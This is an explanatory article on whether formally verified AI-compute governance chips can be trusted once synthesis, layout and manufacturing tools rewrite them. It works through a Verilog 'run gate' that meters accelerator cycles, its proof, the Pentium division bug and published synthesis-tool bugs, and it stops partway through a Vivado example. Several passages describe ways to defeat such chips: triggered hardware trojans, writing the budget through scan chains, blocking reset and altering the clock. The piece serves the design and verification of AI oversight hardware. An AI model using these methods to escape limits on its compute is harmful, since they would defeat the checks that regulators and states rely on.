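# Trust in chip design tools: how a verified governance chip can still come out wrong

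## How a chip is made from a written design, and why a governance chip depends on software

A governance chip is a chip, or part of a larger chip, that verifies or limits the use of an AI accelerator, the kind of processor on which companies train and run large AI models. Some researchers see the hardware as a good place to check what developers do, because frontier AI development needs large numbers of accelerators and very few companies make them. Part of the appeal is that engineers can prove mathematically that a small circuit obeys its rule. However, the proof applies to the circuit's written design. Software translates that design into logic gates and then into geometric shapes, and a factory turns the shapes into silicon, so anyone who relies on the finished chip also relies on the software and the factory.

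### What a governance chip would do

Much of the recent discussion concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world and have access to the data and instructions passing between them. It could sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing anything else about the model. Its owner, or a group of states, could also configure it to enforce rules, such as blocking training runs above a certain size or stopping the accelerator if nobody has installed the latest firmware for three months.

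*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) turns this into 25 design goals. Three of them concern trust in the device itself. It must contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control and no intentional flaw that would let insiders bypass the guarantees, and third parties must be able to verify that it operates as expected. These three goals are the main reason for having a separate processor. Nvidia will not publish the design of its accelerators, but a smaller, simpler block could be open source without revealing trade secrets, and outsiders could audit it.

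Even this smaller block would be complex. Petrie and Aarne want it to do public-key cryptography, generate random numbers, keep time, resist voltage attacks and be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years. Nobody will check a circuit of that size by eye. Petrie and colleagues add that the supply chain must be secure and monitored to the satisfaction of every relevant party. That supply chain includes the software that produces the layout as well as the factory.

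Governments and companies are currently adopting much simpler measures. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. Eastland reported in early December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had given it. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final text was still to come. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would count periodic on-site audits as a mechanism, so the Act may not require anything new inside the chip. Nvidia, meanwhile, announced on 30 November that some overseas cloud providers must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips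 they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communication delays. The delay limits how far away a chip can be because no signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond comes from at most 150 kilometres away. While all these measures establish where a chip is, a guarantee processor would have to establish what the chip has computed and stop it if necessary, which takes far more logic and leaves far more room for mistakes.

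### The run gate

Several proposals for metering use fall between location checks and the full guarantee processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes measuring use in clock cycles. A regulator signs a small file that states a number of cycles, the chip it is for and a licence number, and the chip adds the cycles to its allowance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance that falls by one for every authorised operation. Petrie and Aarne also include a version in which the guarantee processor blocks an accelerator that has run too long without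 a fresh licence.

The core of these schemes is a circuit small enough to print in full. The version below, the run gate, is simplified for illustration and written in Verilog, one of the two standard languages for describing hardware.

```verilog
module run_gate (
  input         clk, reset, licence_ok,
  input  [63:0] grant,
  output        enable
);
  reg [63:0] budget;

  assign enable = (budget != 0);

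  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)           budget <= 0;
    else if (licence_ok) budget <= grant;
    else if (enable)     budget <= budget - 1;
endmodule
```

The register `budget` holds the number of cycles the accelerator may still run. The output `enable` is high only while `budget` is above zero, and it controls the accelerator's clock, so the accelerator runs exactly when `enable` is high. Each cycle it runs reduces `budget` by one. The register reloads only when `licence_ok` goes high for a cycle. A separate circuit raises that signal after checking the issuer's signature, that the licence names this chip, and that the chip has not used the licence before. Without the last check, one licence could be reused for ever. At 1.5 GHz, ninety days come to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ cycles, which fits easily into 64 bits.

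The run gate should obey the rule E ≤ G at all times, where E is the number of cycles since reset in which `enable` has been high and G is the sum of all the grants the circuit has accepted. To prove this, one shows that `budget` never exceeds G − E. Both are zero after reset, and each cycle of running reduces both by one. A new licence adds the full grant to G but sets `budget` to the value of the grant, discarding whatever remained, so `budget` still cannot exceed G − E. Since `budget` cannot be negative, E cannot exceed G. Engineers call a proof of this kind, which covers every allowed input rather than a sample, formal verification.

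### From specification to package

The lines above are written at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes a design as registers and the logic between them. The table lists the steps before and after RTL, with some of the programs engineers commonly use. These programs are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools, and together they make up the toolchain.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Typical software |
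|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Requirements | A document, sometimes with formal properties | Mostly ordinary office software |
| RTL | The specification | Verilog or VHDL files | Text editors; simulators such as Synopsys VCS or Verilator |
| Synthesis | RTL, a library of gates, speed targets | Netlist | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus, Yosys |
| Placement and routing | Netlist, the shapes of the gates | Layout | Cadence Innovus, Synopsys IC Compiler II, OpenROAD |
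| Final checks and tape-out | Layout, netlist, the factory's rules | A layout file for the factory | Siemens Calibre, Synopsys PrimeTime |
| Masks | The layout file | Patterned plates | Correction software such as Calibre or Synopsys Proteus |
| Wafer | Masks, blank silicon | A wafer carrying many copies of the chip | The factory's process-control software |
| Test | The wafer, test patterns | A record of the working copies | Pattern generators such as Siemens Tessent |
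| Package | Working copies, a base, memory | The finished chip | Package design tools such as Cadence Allegro; test programs |

The specification for the run gate could be a single sentence, and even that sentence could be wrong. Petrie and Aarne point out that a cycle counter, unlike a clock, lets an operator secretly leave a chip idle and save up the usage. If the specification doesn't account for this, no later step will fix it. Someone then writes the RTL, though much of the RTL in a commercial chip comes from outside suppliers or from programs that generate Verilog.

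Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires that connect them. The tool works out which registers and operations the text describes, simplifies the logic, and builds it from a library of ready-made gates for the chosen foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). The run gate becomes 64 flip-flops, one for each bit of `budget`, together with a subtractor and a tree of gates that tests whether any bit is 1. The tool chooses this structure and can change it. If the tree is too slow, the tool may compute `enable` a cycle early and store it in a separate flip-flop. If the tool's analysis shows that some logic can never affect an output, it deletes that logic. Synthesis would be of little use without this freedom to rewrite, but it also means that a bug in the tool can change a verified design.

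Around this stage, engineers usually use a tool to link the flip-flops into scan chains, which do not appear in the Verilog. Scan chains are long shift registers through which factory test equipment can read and write every bit. In scan mode, a tester can write any number into `budget`. The guarantee therefore also depends on the fuse or lock that closes the test port before the chip leaves the manufacturer, and a proof about the Verilog above does not cover that fuse or lock.

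Placement and routing give each gate a position and each connection a path through a dozen or more layers of metal. The program also edits the netlist, adding buffers, swapping gates for stronger or weaker ones and building the network that distributes the clock. Physical delay becomes important at this stage. In the RTL, `budget - 1` takes no time, but on silicon a borrow may have to travel across 64 bit positions before the next clock tick, and if it arrives late, the register stores a wrong number. Timing software checks for this, relying on the foundry's figures for the speed of each gate.

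The result is the layout, which defines the shapes on every layer. More programs check that the shapes obey the foundry's rules on width and spacing, then derive a circuit from the shapes and compare it with the netlist. If the layout passes, the company releases it for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

The foundry or a specialist mask maker then uses software to change the shapes again. Features finer than the wavelength of the light that prints them would come out blurred and shortened if copied exactly, so the software distorts the shapes in advance to compensate. The masks are therefore intentionally different from the layout, and a designer needs the manufacturer's help to compare the two. The foundry uses dozens of masks to build up the circuit on a wafer over a period of months.

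Testers then probe each copy on the wafer, using patterns that software has generated from the netlist. These patterns are good at finding broken or touching wires, but they cannot reveal a mistake already in the netlist, because the expected answers come from the same netlist. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, mounts the working copies (in an AI accelerator, next to stacks of memory) and tests them again. At some point before sale, the maker also fixes the chip's identity and the public key it will use to check licences, often by burning tiny fuses. If those fuses held a different key, the run gate would accept somebody else's licences, even with every logic gate in its proper place.

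### The objection

Write B(RTL) for the set of all input and output sequences, cycle by cycle, that the RTL allows, and do the same for the netlist, the layout and the chip. A proof about the run gate establishes that every sequence in B(RTL) obeys the rule E ≤ G. The conclusion that a regulator or a treaty partner wants is about B(chip), and to reach it one needs the whole of this chain:

B(chip) ⊆ B(layout) ⊆ B(netlist) ⊆ B(RTL) ⊆ sequences that obey the rule

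The proof establishes only the rightmost inclusion. The objection is therefore that a proof about the RTL establishes nothing about the chip unless every later translation preserves behaviour. Suppose the Verilog and its proof are correct, but a fault in synthesis lets the subtractor act once when `budget` is already zero. The register wraps round to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and at 1.5 GHz `enable` stays high for about 390 years.

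The links in the chain also need different kinds of evidence. An RTL file and a netlist are both mathematical objects, so a program can in principle prove that one matches the other. Silicon is physical, so only measurement and inspection can support the claim that it matches its layout. Even if all the inclusions hold, the sequences record only the signals that somebody chose to model. This gap matters for a device that must contain no surveillance backdoor, because a chip can produce the right outputs on every cycle and still leak a secret key through its power consumption.

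Chip companies put every product through these same tools, and the products mostly work. That is some evidence that the tools are reliable, but it is weaker for a governance chip because it comes largely from faults that customers notice. If a run gate's `enable` signal is stuck high, the accelerator performs perfectly and never needs a licence, so its owner has no reason to complain and some reason to keep quiet.

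The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. For the run gate, it may include the specification, the program that checked the proof, the synthesis tool, the placement and routing software, the foundry's models of its gates, the mask software, the foundry itself, the lock on the test port and whoever burns the fuses. One could also add the compilers used to build each program and the computers that run it. A check can remove an item from this list, but it usually adds another. If a separate program compares the netlist with the RTL, nobody needs to trust the synthesis tool for that step, but they do need to trust the comparison program. The exchange is a good one when the new item is simpler than the one it replaces, or comes from someone with different interests.

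*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on a chip. This would make a physical attack difficult, because the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. But if all the blocks are synthesized from the same RTL by the same tool, a single fault in the tool may well appear in every copy.

### Accidents and sabotage

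The discussion so far applies to both accidental and deliberate faults, but the two call for very different checks. An accidental bug is far more likely to hit some other part of the chip than the run gate. It will often show up in routine tests or in another customer's product, and a rival company's tool probably does not share it. Someone who plants a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture, can target the run gate with a change that the known checks miss. They can also keep the trojan inactive until it receives a trigger. If it opens the gate only when a licence file contains one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second should expect to take about 10²² years to find it. A long record of clean tests is therefore good evidence against accidental bugs but almost no evidence against a trojan of this kind.

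How worrying this is depends on who might cheat. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary, meaning one that would break the rules if it could avoid detection. Such a company could involve only a few trusted employees in the cheating (although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud), and it normally buys its accelerators from another company. A national regulator can name a chip designer and a foundry that it trusts and rely on them without further checks.

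That option is not available under an international agreement, because the states under inspection may help to design and manufacture the device used to inspect them. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert effort. They give two examples of subtle weaknesses, an enclosure that happens to be weak against one type of laser attack and a component on the accelerator's data path whose wires influence each other electrically under the right conditions. They concede that such weaknesses "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against".

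One state worries that its rival's run gates will stay open after the budget runs out. The rival worries that a hidden signal will close its run gates while budget remains, or introduce small errors into its training runs. Petrie and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent. The rule E ≤ G addresses only the first fear, since a chip that never runs also satisfies it. To reassure both sides, `enable` must be high if and only if `budget` is above zero, and each side must be able to check this without trusting the other.

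Petrie and Aarne answer such worries with the fair point that a governance chip does not have to be perfectly secure, as long as cheating costs more than it gains. That seems right for physical tampering, because an attacker has to open devices one by one, and a treaty violation on a useful scale might require thousands of them. The point is much less reassuring about the toolchain, because a change made before the masks exist is present in every chip made from them, and the attacker may be able to use it a million times at no extra expense.

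The chip industry has no neutral suppliers to turn to either. Most accelerators now in use are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading suppliers of commercial EDA tools are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. China would have to accept a layout produced by largely American software and a chip made in a Taiwanese foundry, and the United States would be unlikely to accept the Chinese equivalents. Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to address distrust of the manufacturer, such as physically scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with a published design. But a scan can only show that the chip matches the layout, so the chip will pass even if a design program made the layout itself wrong.

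## What formal verification proves about a chip design

Formal verification needs a model of the design, a specification, and an argument that the model obeys the specification. For hardware, the model usually comes straight from the RTL, which a tool reads as a set of registers and a rule for computing their next values from their current values and the inputs. The specification is a statement about those values that should hold in every cycle, for instance that `enable` is never high once the accelerator has used up its grant. Engineers produce the argument in two main ways. In model checking, a program searches for a violation and, if all goes well, shows that none exists. In theorem proving, a person writes the argument and a program checks each step.

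### Model checking

A state of the design is one combination of values in all its registers, and every clock tick moves the design from one state to another. Even the run gate has too many states for a program to verify it by starting from reset and checking that none of the states it can reach is bad. The 64 bits of `budget` alone allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, and a program that checked a billion of them a second would need almost 600 years. Each additional register bit doubles the number of states, and engineers call this growth the state explosion problem.

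Modern tools therefore reason about huge numbers of states at once. In a bounded search, the tool joins k copies of the next-state logic end to end to form one large formula that describes k cycles of operation. It then adds the condition that the specification fails somewhere in those cycles. A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. Engineers can use any values it finds to reproduce the bug exactly, cycle by cycle, so bounded search is very useful even when they never complete a proof.

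If no such values exist, the design is correct for every possible input over k cycles. For the run gate and k = 100, that covers 2⁶⁶⁰⁰ input sequences. But 100 cycles at 1.5 GHz last less than a tenth of a microsecond. Suppose the circuit that stores used licences has room for 1,000 of them and then overwrites the oldest. A search of 100 cycles can't find this fault, because the circuit can't accept 1,001 licences in that time.

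Induction removes the time limit. The tool shows that the specification holds after reset, and then that if it holds in any state, it still holds one cycle later. To try this on the run gate, an engineer adds two counters that exist only in the proof, u for the cycles used and g for the cycles granted. The value of `budget` is b. The natural property to prove is u ≤ g, but the proof fails immediately. The solver finds a state in which u and g are both 10 and b is 5. The accelerator can then run for another cycle, which raises u to 11, above g.

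The real run gate can never reach that state, but the statement u ≤ g does not exclude it. Examining several consecutive cycles does not help either, because the solver can start with a false budget large enough to delay the violation past the last cycle examined. The engineer has to prove the stronger statement u + b = g.

### The run gate proof

This takes some care over what g means. In the Verilog above, a new licence replaces whatever is left in `budget`, so g has to count the cycles granted minus any that a newer licence cancelled. There is also a small trap in the reload cycle. If `budget` is above zero when the licence arrives, the accelerator is running, and it uses one more cycle of the old grant before the new value takes effect. With n for the size of the new grant, the possibilities are:

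| At the clock tick | u becomes | b becomes | g becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No licence, accelerator running | u + 1 | b − 1 | g |
| No licence, accelerator stopped | u | 0 | g |
| Licence for n cycles, accelerator running | u + 1 | n | u + 1 + n |
| Licence for n cycles, accelerator stopped | u | n | u + n |

In every row, if u + b = g before the tick, it also holds after the tick. Reset sets all three to zero, so the equality holds at the start and therefore always. Since `enable` is high exactly when b is above zero, and b = g − u, `enable` is high exactly when u is below g. The rule E ≤ G also follows, because u equals E and g can never exceed G, the sum of all accepted grants. The equality is stronger than the old rule because it also rules out a gate that closes while granted cycles remain.

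A solver should need only seconds for this. Most of the work was in finding the equation, and some model checkers search for such strengthened statements automatically. They do well with control logic and less well with arithmetic, and they have no fixed limit on design size. A tool may prove a simple property of a block with tens of thousands of registers, because few of the registers affect the property, but fail on a single wide multiplier. When a design is too hard to prove whole, engineers often cut it into pieces and prove each piece under assumptions about its neighbours, which they must also prove.

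### Theorem proving

In a theorem prover such as Coq, HOL4 or ACL2, an engineer defines the circuit and the specification in a formal logic, then proves through a series of lemmas that the circuit meets the specification. In Coq and HOL4, a small program at the core of the prover checks every step, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not let a false theorem through. ACL2 has no such core, so its users have to trust the prover's code as a whole. The table above is nearly the whole proof for the run gate. A theorem prover can establish the result for a budget register of any width, or for a chip with any number of copies, whereas a model checker normally handles one size at a time. Theorem proving takes skilled labour, often far more than the design itself took.

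In *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues applied this approach to a complete device, a light that responds to commands from a network. In Coq, they described its control program, the driver for its network hardware, a compiler and a processor that runs the open RISC-V instruction set. They then proved, in one theorem about the whole system, that the signals the processor exchanges with the outside world follow the specification whatever packets arrive. A run gate that checks licences in software would be rather similar, with cryptography added.

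A single theorem requires the proofs to fit together. The compiler proof and the processor proof cannot rest on different assumptions about an instruction, because both use the same formal description of it. However, the theorem stops at the description of the processor in Kami, a hardware language built inside Coq. To get a working light, the team translated that description into Bluespec, another hardware language, then into Verilog, and loaded the result onto a programmable chip. No theorem covers those translations. The theorem also does not cover the network hardware or the light, which appear in it only as assumptions about their signals.

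### What the run gate proof takes for granted

The run gate proof has similar limits. It treats `licence_ok` as an input that may go high at any time and counts every accepted licence as a grant. If the signature circuit accepts a forgery, u + b = g still holds, with a larger g. If the memory of used licences clears when the power goes off, the owner could restart the chip and reload the same ninety-day licence indefinitely, and the proof would still hold.

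The proof also assumes that the chip starts from a reset. When a chip powers up, its flip-flops hold arbitrary values until the reset signal clears them. If the 64 bits of `budget` started with random values, the average allowance would be about 195 years, so an owner who could block the reset signal would not need any other attack.

The proof counts ticks of `clk`, so it assumes that the accelerator runs from the same clock. If the accelerator had its own clock running twice as fast, it would run two cycles for each one counted. The model also assumes that the subtractor always finishes before the register stores its new value, but an attacker might break this assumption by shortening a single tick.

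The proof also assumes that other programs interpret the Verilog as the verification tool does. The tool proves a theorem about the circuit it constructed from the text, and for some parts of the language another program may construct something different. For example, if the condition of an `if` is unknown, a Verilog simulator takes the `else` branch. A real wire is either high or low, so the chip may reload `budget` where the simulation showed no reload.

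The specification may be wrong. A buyer who renews a licence with a billion cycles left loses them, and the proof doesn't show whether the regulator and the buyer wanted that. In the two reload rows of the table, the equation holds because of how g is defined. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on the words "minus any that a newer licence cancelled" than on the algebra.

A proof can also be worthless because its assumptions contradict each other or rule out too much. An engineer who accidentally tells the tool that `reset` is always high will get an instant proof, since u, b and g then stay at zero and the accelerator never runs. To catch such mistakes, engineers also have the tool look for an example, such as a run in which a licence arrives and the accelerator starts, and they reject the proof if it can't find one.

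### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium division bug, which cost Intel $475 million, is the best-known hardware specification error, if it was a specification error. In October 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Intel had already found the fault in internal tests that May and thought it trivial. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace the faulty chips for every customer.

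The Pentium performs long division in base four. It picks each digit of the quotient from a table of 2,048 cells, using seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. The digits run from −2 to 2, and the negative ones let a later digit correct a slightly wrong choice. Five cells contained 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct. Edelman (1997) proved that the only divisors at risk have six consecutive 1s in particular positions, and only about one random division in 9 billion comes out wrong.

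An error that rare is hard to find by testing. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculated that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would hit the error about every 75 minutes. But engineers have only simulators until the chip exists, and at, say, a thousand simulated divisions a second, the same search would take more than three months.

People who have studied the bug disagree about how the table went wrong, which matters because different checks catch different mistakes. In an Intel white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), Sharangpani and Barton wrote that they had generated a correct table, but that a script left out a few entries when transferring it into the chip's logic array. Halfhill repeated this in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (1995) and added that nobody had checked the copy. Mike Barton, an Intel manager,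 wrote to the magazine that the article was the most accurate he had seen, but he is probably the white paper's co-author, so his letter is hardly independent support.

Robert Colwell, who led the design of the next Intel processor, gave a different account in his memoirs. He wrote that managers pressed the engineers to shrink the circuit shortly before release. By his account, the testers trusted the engineers' proof that a smaller table would work, but the proof was wrong.

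For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff tested both accounts by reading the pattern of transistors in a faulty Pentium under a microscope and reconstructing the table. He found 16 missing entries, only five of which can cause an error. All 16 lie between the correct upper boundary of the "2" region and a line one-eighth lower. The Pentium's fast adder leaves some carries unresolved, so a lookup can land one cell too low, and the designers had to move some of the boundaries to allow for this. Somebody also moved the upper boundary, which should have stayed where it was. Pratt had suspected the same mistake from the pattern of wrong answers alone.

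An error in calculating the table seems the best explanation, since a copying slip would be unlikely to remove exactly the cells between two lines. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was the program that calculated the table, which would make the official account technically true but misleading. He also doubts Colwell's version, because the previous processor, the 486, had no such table to shrink and the Pentium's array had eight unused rows.

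Comparing the intended table with the finished one would have revealed the error if the script had lost the entries, but not if the intended table was itself wrong. The Pentium contained a circuit for checking the table against a stored checksum, but Shirriff points out that it was useless here because it confirmed the wrong values. To find the mistake, somebody had to compare the table with the mathematical definition of division.

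Pratt concludes that tests meant to exercise every reachable part of a design will skip any part that the designers wrongly believe to be unreachable, and that proofs checked only by hand create false confidence. The missing cells illustrate the first point. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the main source for there having been a proof is Colwell's story. Intel repaired the design by filling all the unused cells with 2, which removed the troublesome boundary, made the logic about a third smaller and left less to prove.

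### What companies verify today

Chip companies took formal methods much more seriously after 1994. Before AMD's K5 processor went on sale, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used the ACL2 theorem prover to prove its division routine correct. By 2009, Kaivola and colleagues at Intel had reported that they formally verified the central execution unit of the Core i7 and dropped coverage-driven testing of that unit. The work took about twenty person-years, while Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing the whole guarantee processor would take 10 to 40.

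Engineers still often apply formal verification to arithmetic units and to control logic, such as the circuits that decide which part of a chip may use a shared memory next. Many more companies use equivalence checking, which compares two versions of a design but does not check whether either does what was intended. Siemens EDA's *The 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* put the use of formal techniques at 19% of respondents in 2007 and about 32% in 2012, although a change in the questions makes the figures hard to compare. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*, more than a third of projects for application-specific chips now use formal property checking. Most still do not, and a project counts as a user even if it proves only a few properties of one block.

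Engineers use simulation to check most of what formal verification doesn't cover. They feed the design millions of partly random instruction sequences and compare the results with a reference model, or load the design into special hardware that runs it fast enough to start an operating system. These methods can test the whole chip together with its software, but they cover only a sample of its possible behaviour.

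Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that most respondents working on manufactured chips needed several attempts, and only 5% reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version back from the factory was fit for production. The 2024 figure was 14.4%, already the lowest in more than twenty years of the survey, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

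The 5% is only about 16 people, since Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study: Executive Findings* (2026) counts 320 participants on such projects. Many of them work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells verification software. It does not claim to know why the figure fell, and respondents named firmware, power and timing as causes of failure as well as logic errors, so the survey is not evidence that formal proofs fail. It does show that a company can use modern methods and still get back a chip that doesn't work, often for reasons that no one had written down as a property to prove. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also says that a whole system can fail when hardware, software and power interact, even if every block passes its checks.

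### How strong a guarantee can be

Some AI safety researchers hope for much more from proofs than chip companies do. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, and a larger group around David Dalrymple has proposed AI systems with formal safety guarantees about the physical world. Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no engineered system has such a guarantee. Omohundro answered at length in the comments, and a chip engineer joined the discussion.

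Much of Dickson's essay argues that some things are too complicated to model, an objection that has little force against the run gate. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years, starting from measurements of that body that nobody can make. For the proof about the run gate, the gate's entire environment is 66 input bits per cycle, and the reset supplies the starting state. One commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a grander proposal than the researchers had made, and quoted examples from their own writing that include AI hardware with a provable time limit, which is roughly what the run gate is.

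Omohundro's general answer is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. The chip engineer commented that chip designers already have a strong incentive to make their work easy to test and debug, and yet they can formally verify only small parts of it. He gave the example of a 2023 paper on floating-point division, the operation that went wrong in the Pentium. Even with the problem split into smaller ones, the proof for double-precision numbers took seven and a half hours of computing time. Another commenter reasonably replied that the proof has to be run only once.

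Whether a governance chip can be proved correct as a whole therefore depends largely on how much it has to do. Such a proof is clearly feasible for the run gate, but the full guarantee processor is closer to the designs that companies prove only in pieces. Omohundro expects AI to change this, arguing that engineers must already have reasons for believing that the whole chip works and that AI theorem provers will be able to turn those reasons into formal proofs. So far the industry mostly uses AI for other verification tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of bugs, generate tests and analyse test coverage.

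Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving, but he doubts that it will help as much with the model and the specification. The run gate is a small example that supports his doubt. Its proof was five rows of easy algebra, but the definition of g raised a question that only the regulator and the buyer can settle.

Dickson's complaint that proofs are about symbols, not the world, also applies to chips, though less severely than to viruses. He describes the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. A formal tool checked it for internal faults but could not rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer that ran it. Omohundro concedes that nobody can prevent physical failures, but he wants engineers to put a limit on their probability and on the damage they do. This is a sensible aim for random faults in a chip, because manufacturers can measure how often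 these faults happen and build in spare copies of important circuits.

A proof that assumes the supply voltage stays within limits works less well against an attacker, who can choose when the voltage drops. One commenter observed that power sources on circuit diagrams never fail, and another that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow all the official design rules and still make it collapse. Omohundro's answer is to include a specified class of attackers in the model and to add sensors that erase the chip's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The proof then covers only the specified attacks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since one still has to show that the model matches reality. That is true, but the move can be worthwhile, because whether a chip's voltage stays within stated limits is a much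 narrower question than whether its owner can ever exceed a licence, and engineers know how to measure voltages.

Dickson's strongest argument is that even if a machine comes with a flawless proof, a buyer still has to find out whether the machine on the table is the one in the proof, with the same transistors and wires and no hidden additions. Omohundro emphasizes that anyone can check a formal proof without trusting its author, and for RTL he is right. Two rival states could each run their own proof checker on the published Verilog of a run gate without trusting the other's engineers, but they wouldn't learn anything about a particular chip by doing so. Omohundro suggests provably trustworthy records of where each component came from and who made it, but other devices would have to create those records, and someone would have to check that those devices match their own proofs.

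Dickson concludes that any such guarantee needs intensive and continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware, toolchain, source code and design documents, and that AI companies are unlikely to agree to this. Parts of that conclusion are too pessimistic for a small governance chip. Its makers could publish the design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Its logic does not change after manufacture, so a thorough inspection before the enclosure is sealed might replace continuous inspection, provided the enclosure stays intact and somebody monitors the firmware. Inspectors would still need access to the toolchain, because neither the proof nor an inspection of the silicon covers the translation from Verilog into gates.

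## How synthesis tools change a verified design

The synthesis tool is the first program that rewrites a verified design, and some proofs explicitly assume that it works correctly. The proof for Silver, a processor verified in HOL4, assumes that the "toolchain taking Verilog to FPGA bitstreams is bug-free". An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture, and a bitstream is the file that configures it. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) quoted this assumption in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, tested it, and got wrong netlists from almost every tool they tried.

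Most public research on synthesis bugs concerns FPGA tools, which researchers can obtain cheaply. A governance chip made in a foundry would instead go through a tool for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). The early stages of the two kinds of tool are very similar.

### From text to gates

The tool first parses the file, splitting the text into modules, registers and expressions. Mistakes at this stage are often harmless because they crash the program before it produces a netlist. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported that Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, stopped with a failed internal check while working out whether a value was signed.

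The tool then determines the width and sign of every value. Verilog lets a designer add a 4-bit number to a 16-bit one, and the tool has to lengthen the shorter number first. It fills the new positions with zeros if the number is unsigned, or with copies of the leading bit if it is signed, so that a negative number stays negative. Verilog's rules about which case applies are long and rather unintuitive, and a tool that gets them wrong usually gives no warning. Herklotz and Wickerson traced every failure they saw in Intel's Quartus Prime Lite to `$signed`, which converts a value to a signed one.

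Next the tool replaces logic expressions with simpler ones that should give the same results. Herklotz and Wickerson found a bug in this step in a development version of Yosys. Their test design shifts the number 1 to the right by `w * 6` places, where `w` has three bits and Verilog's rules also cut the product to three bits. If `w` is 4, the product is 24, or 11000 in binary. The last three bits are 000, so the correct shift is 0 places and the output should be 1. Yosys's shortcut for shifts by a multiple of a constant kept all the bits of the product, so the resulting circuit shifted by 24 places and gave 0.

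The tool also looks for duplicate registers. If two always hold the same value, it can keep one and connect everything to it. It must check that they match in every cycle, including the first. If it merged a register that resets to 0 with one that resets to 1, any logic that used the removed register would start from the wrong value.

Finally, the tool builds the logic from the gates in the foundry's library, or from ready-made blocks if the target is an FPGA. It relies on a file that describes what each gate does. If that description is wrong, the netlist will be wrong even if the tool has no bugs.

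Optimisation continues during placement and routing. For *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* (2026), Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson ran 57,316 random netlists through this stage of Vivado, AMD's FPGA tool, and compared the circuits before and after. About 3.3% came out different, and the team isolated two bugs. In one, Vivado changed an input of a small reprogrammable table from 1 to 0. AMD confirmed and fixed this bug. In the other, Vivado wrongly took an output of a carry block straight from one of the circuit's inputs. AMD had acknowledged that report but not yet confirmed the bug. Carry blocks do fast addition and subtraction, so on an AMD FPGA they would normally hold the run gate's subtractor. However, many of the random netlists were of a kind that synthesis tools do not currently produce, so ordinary users may be less likely to meet either bug.

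### A one that became a three

The best-known bug that Herklotz and Wickerson found in Vivado, which then belonged to Xilinx, is an error in widening a number. The test design has a two-bit input called `w1` and a register called `r1` that starts at 0. The important line is:

```verilog
if ({-1'b1 == w1}) r1 <= 1'b1;
```

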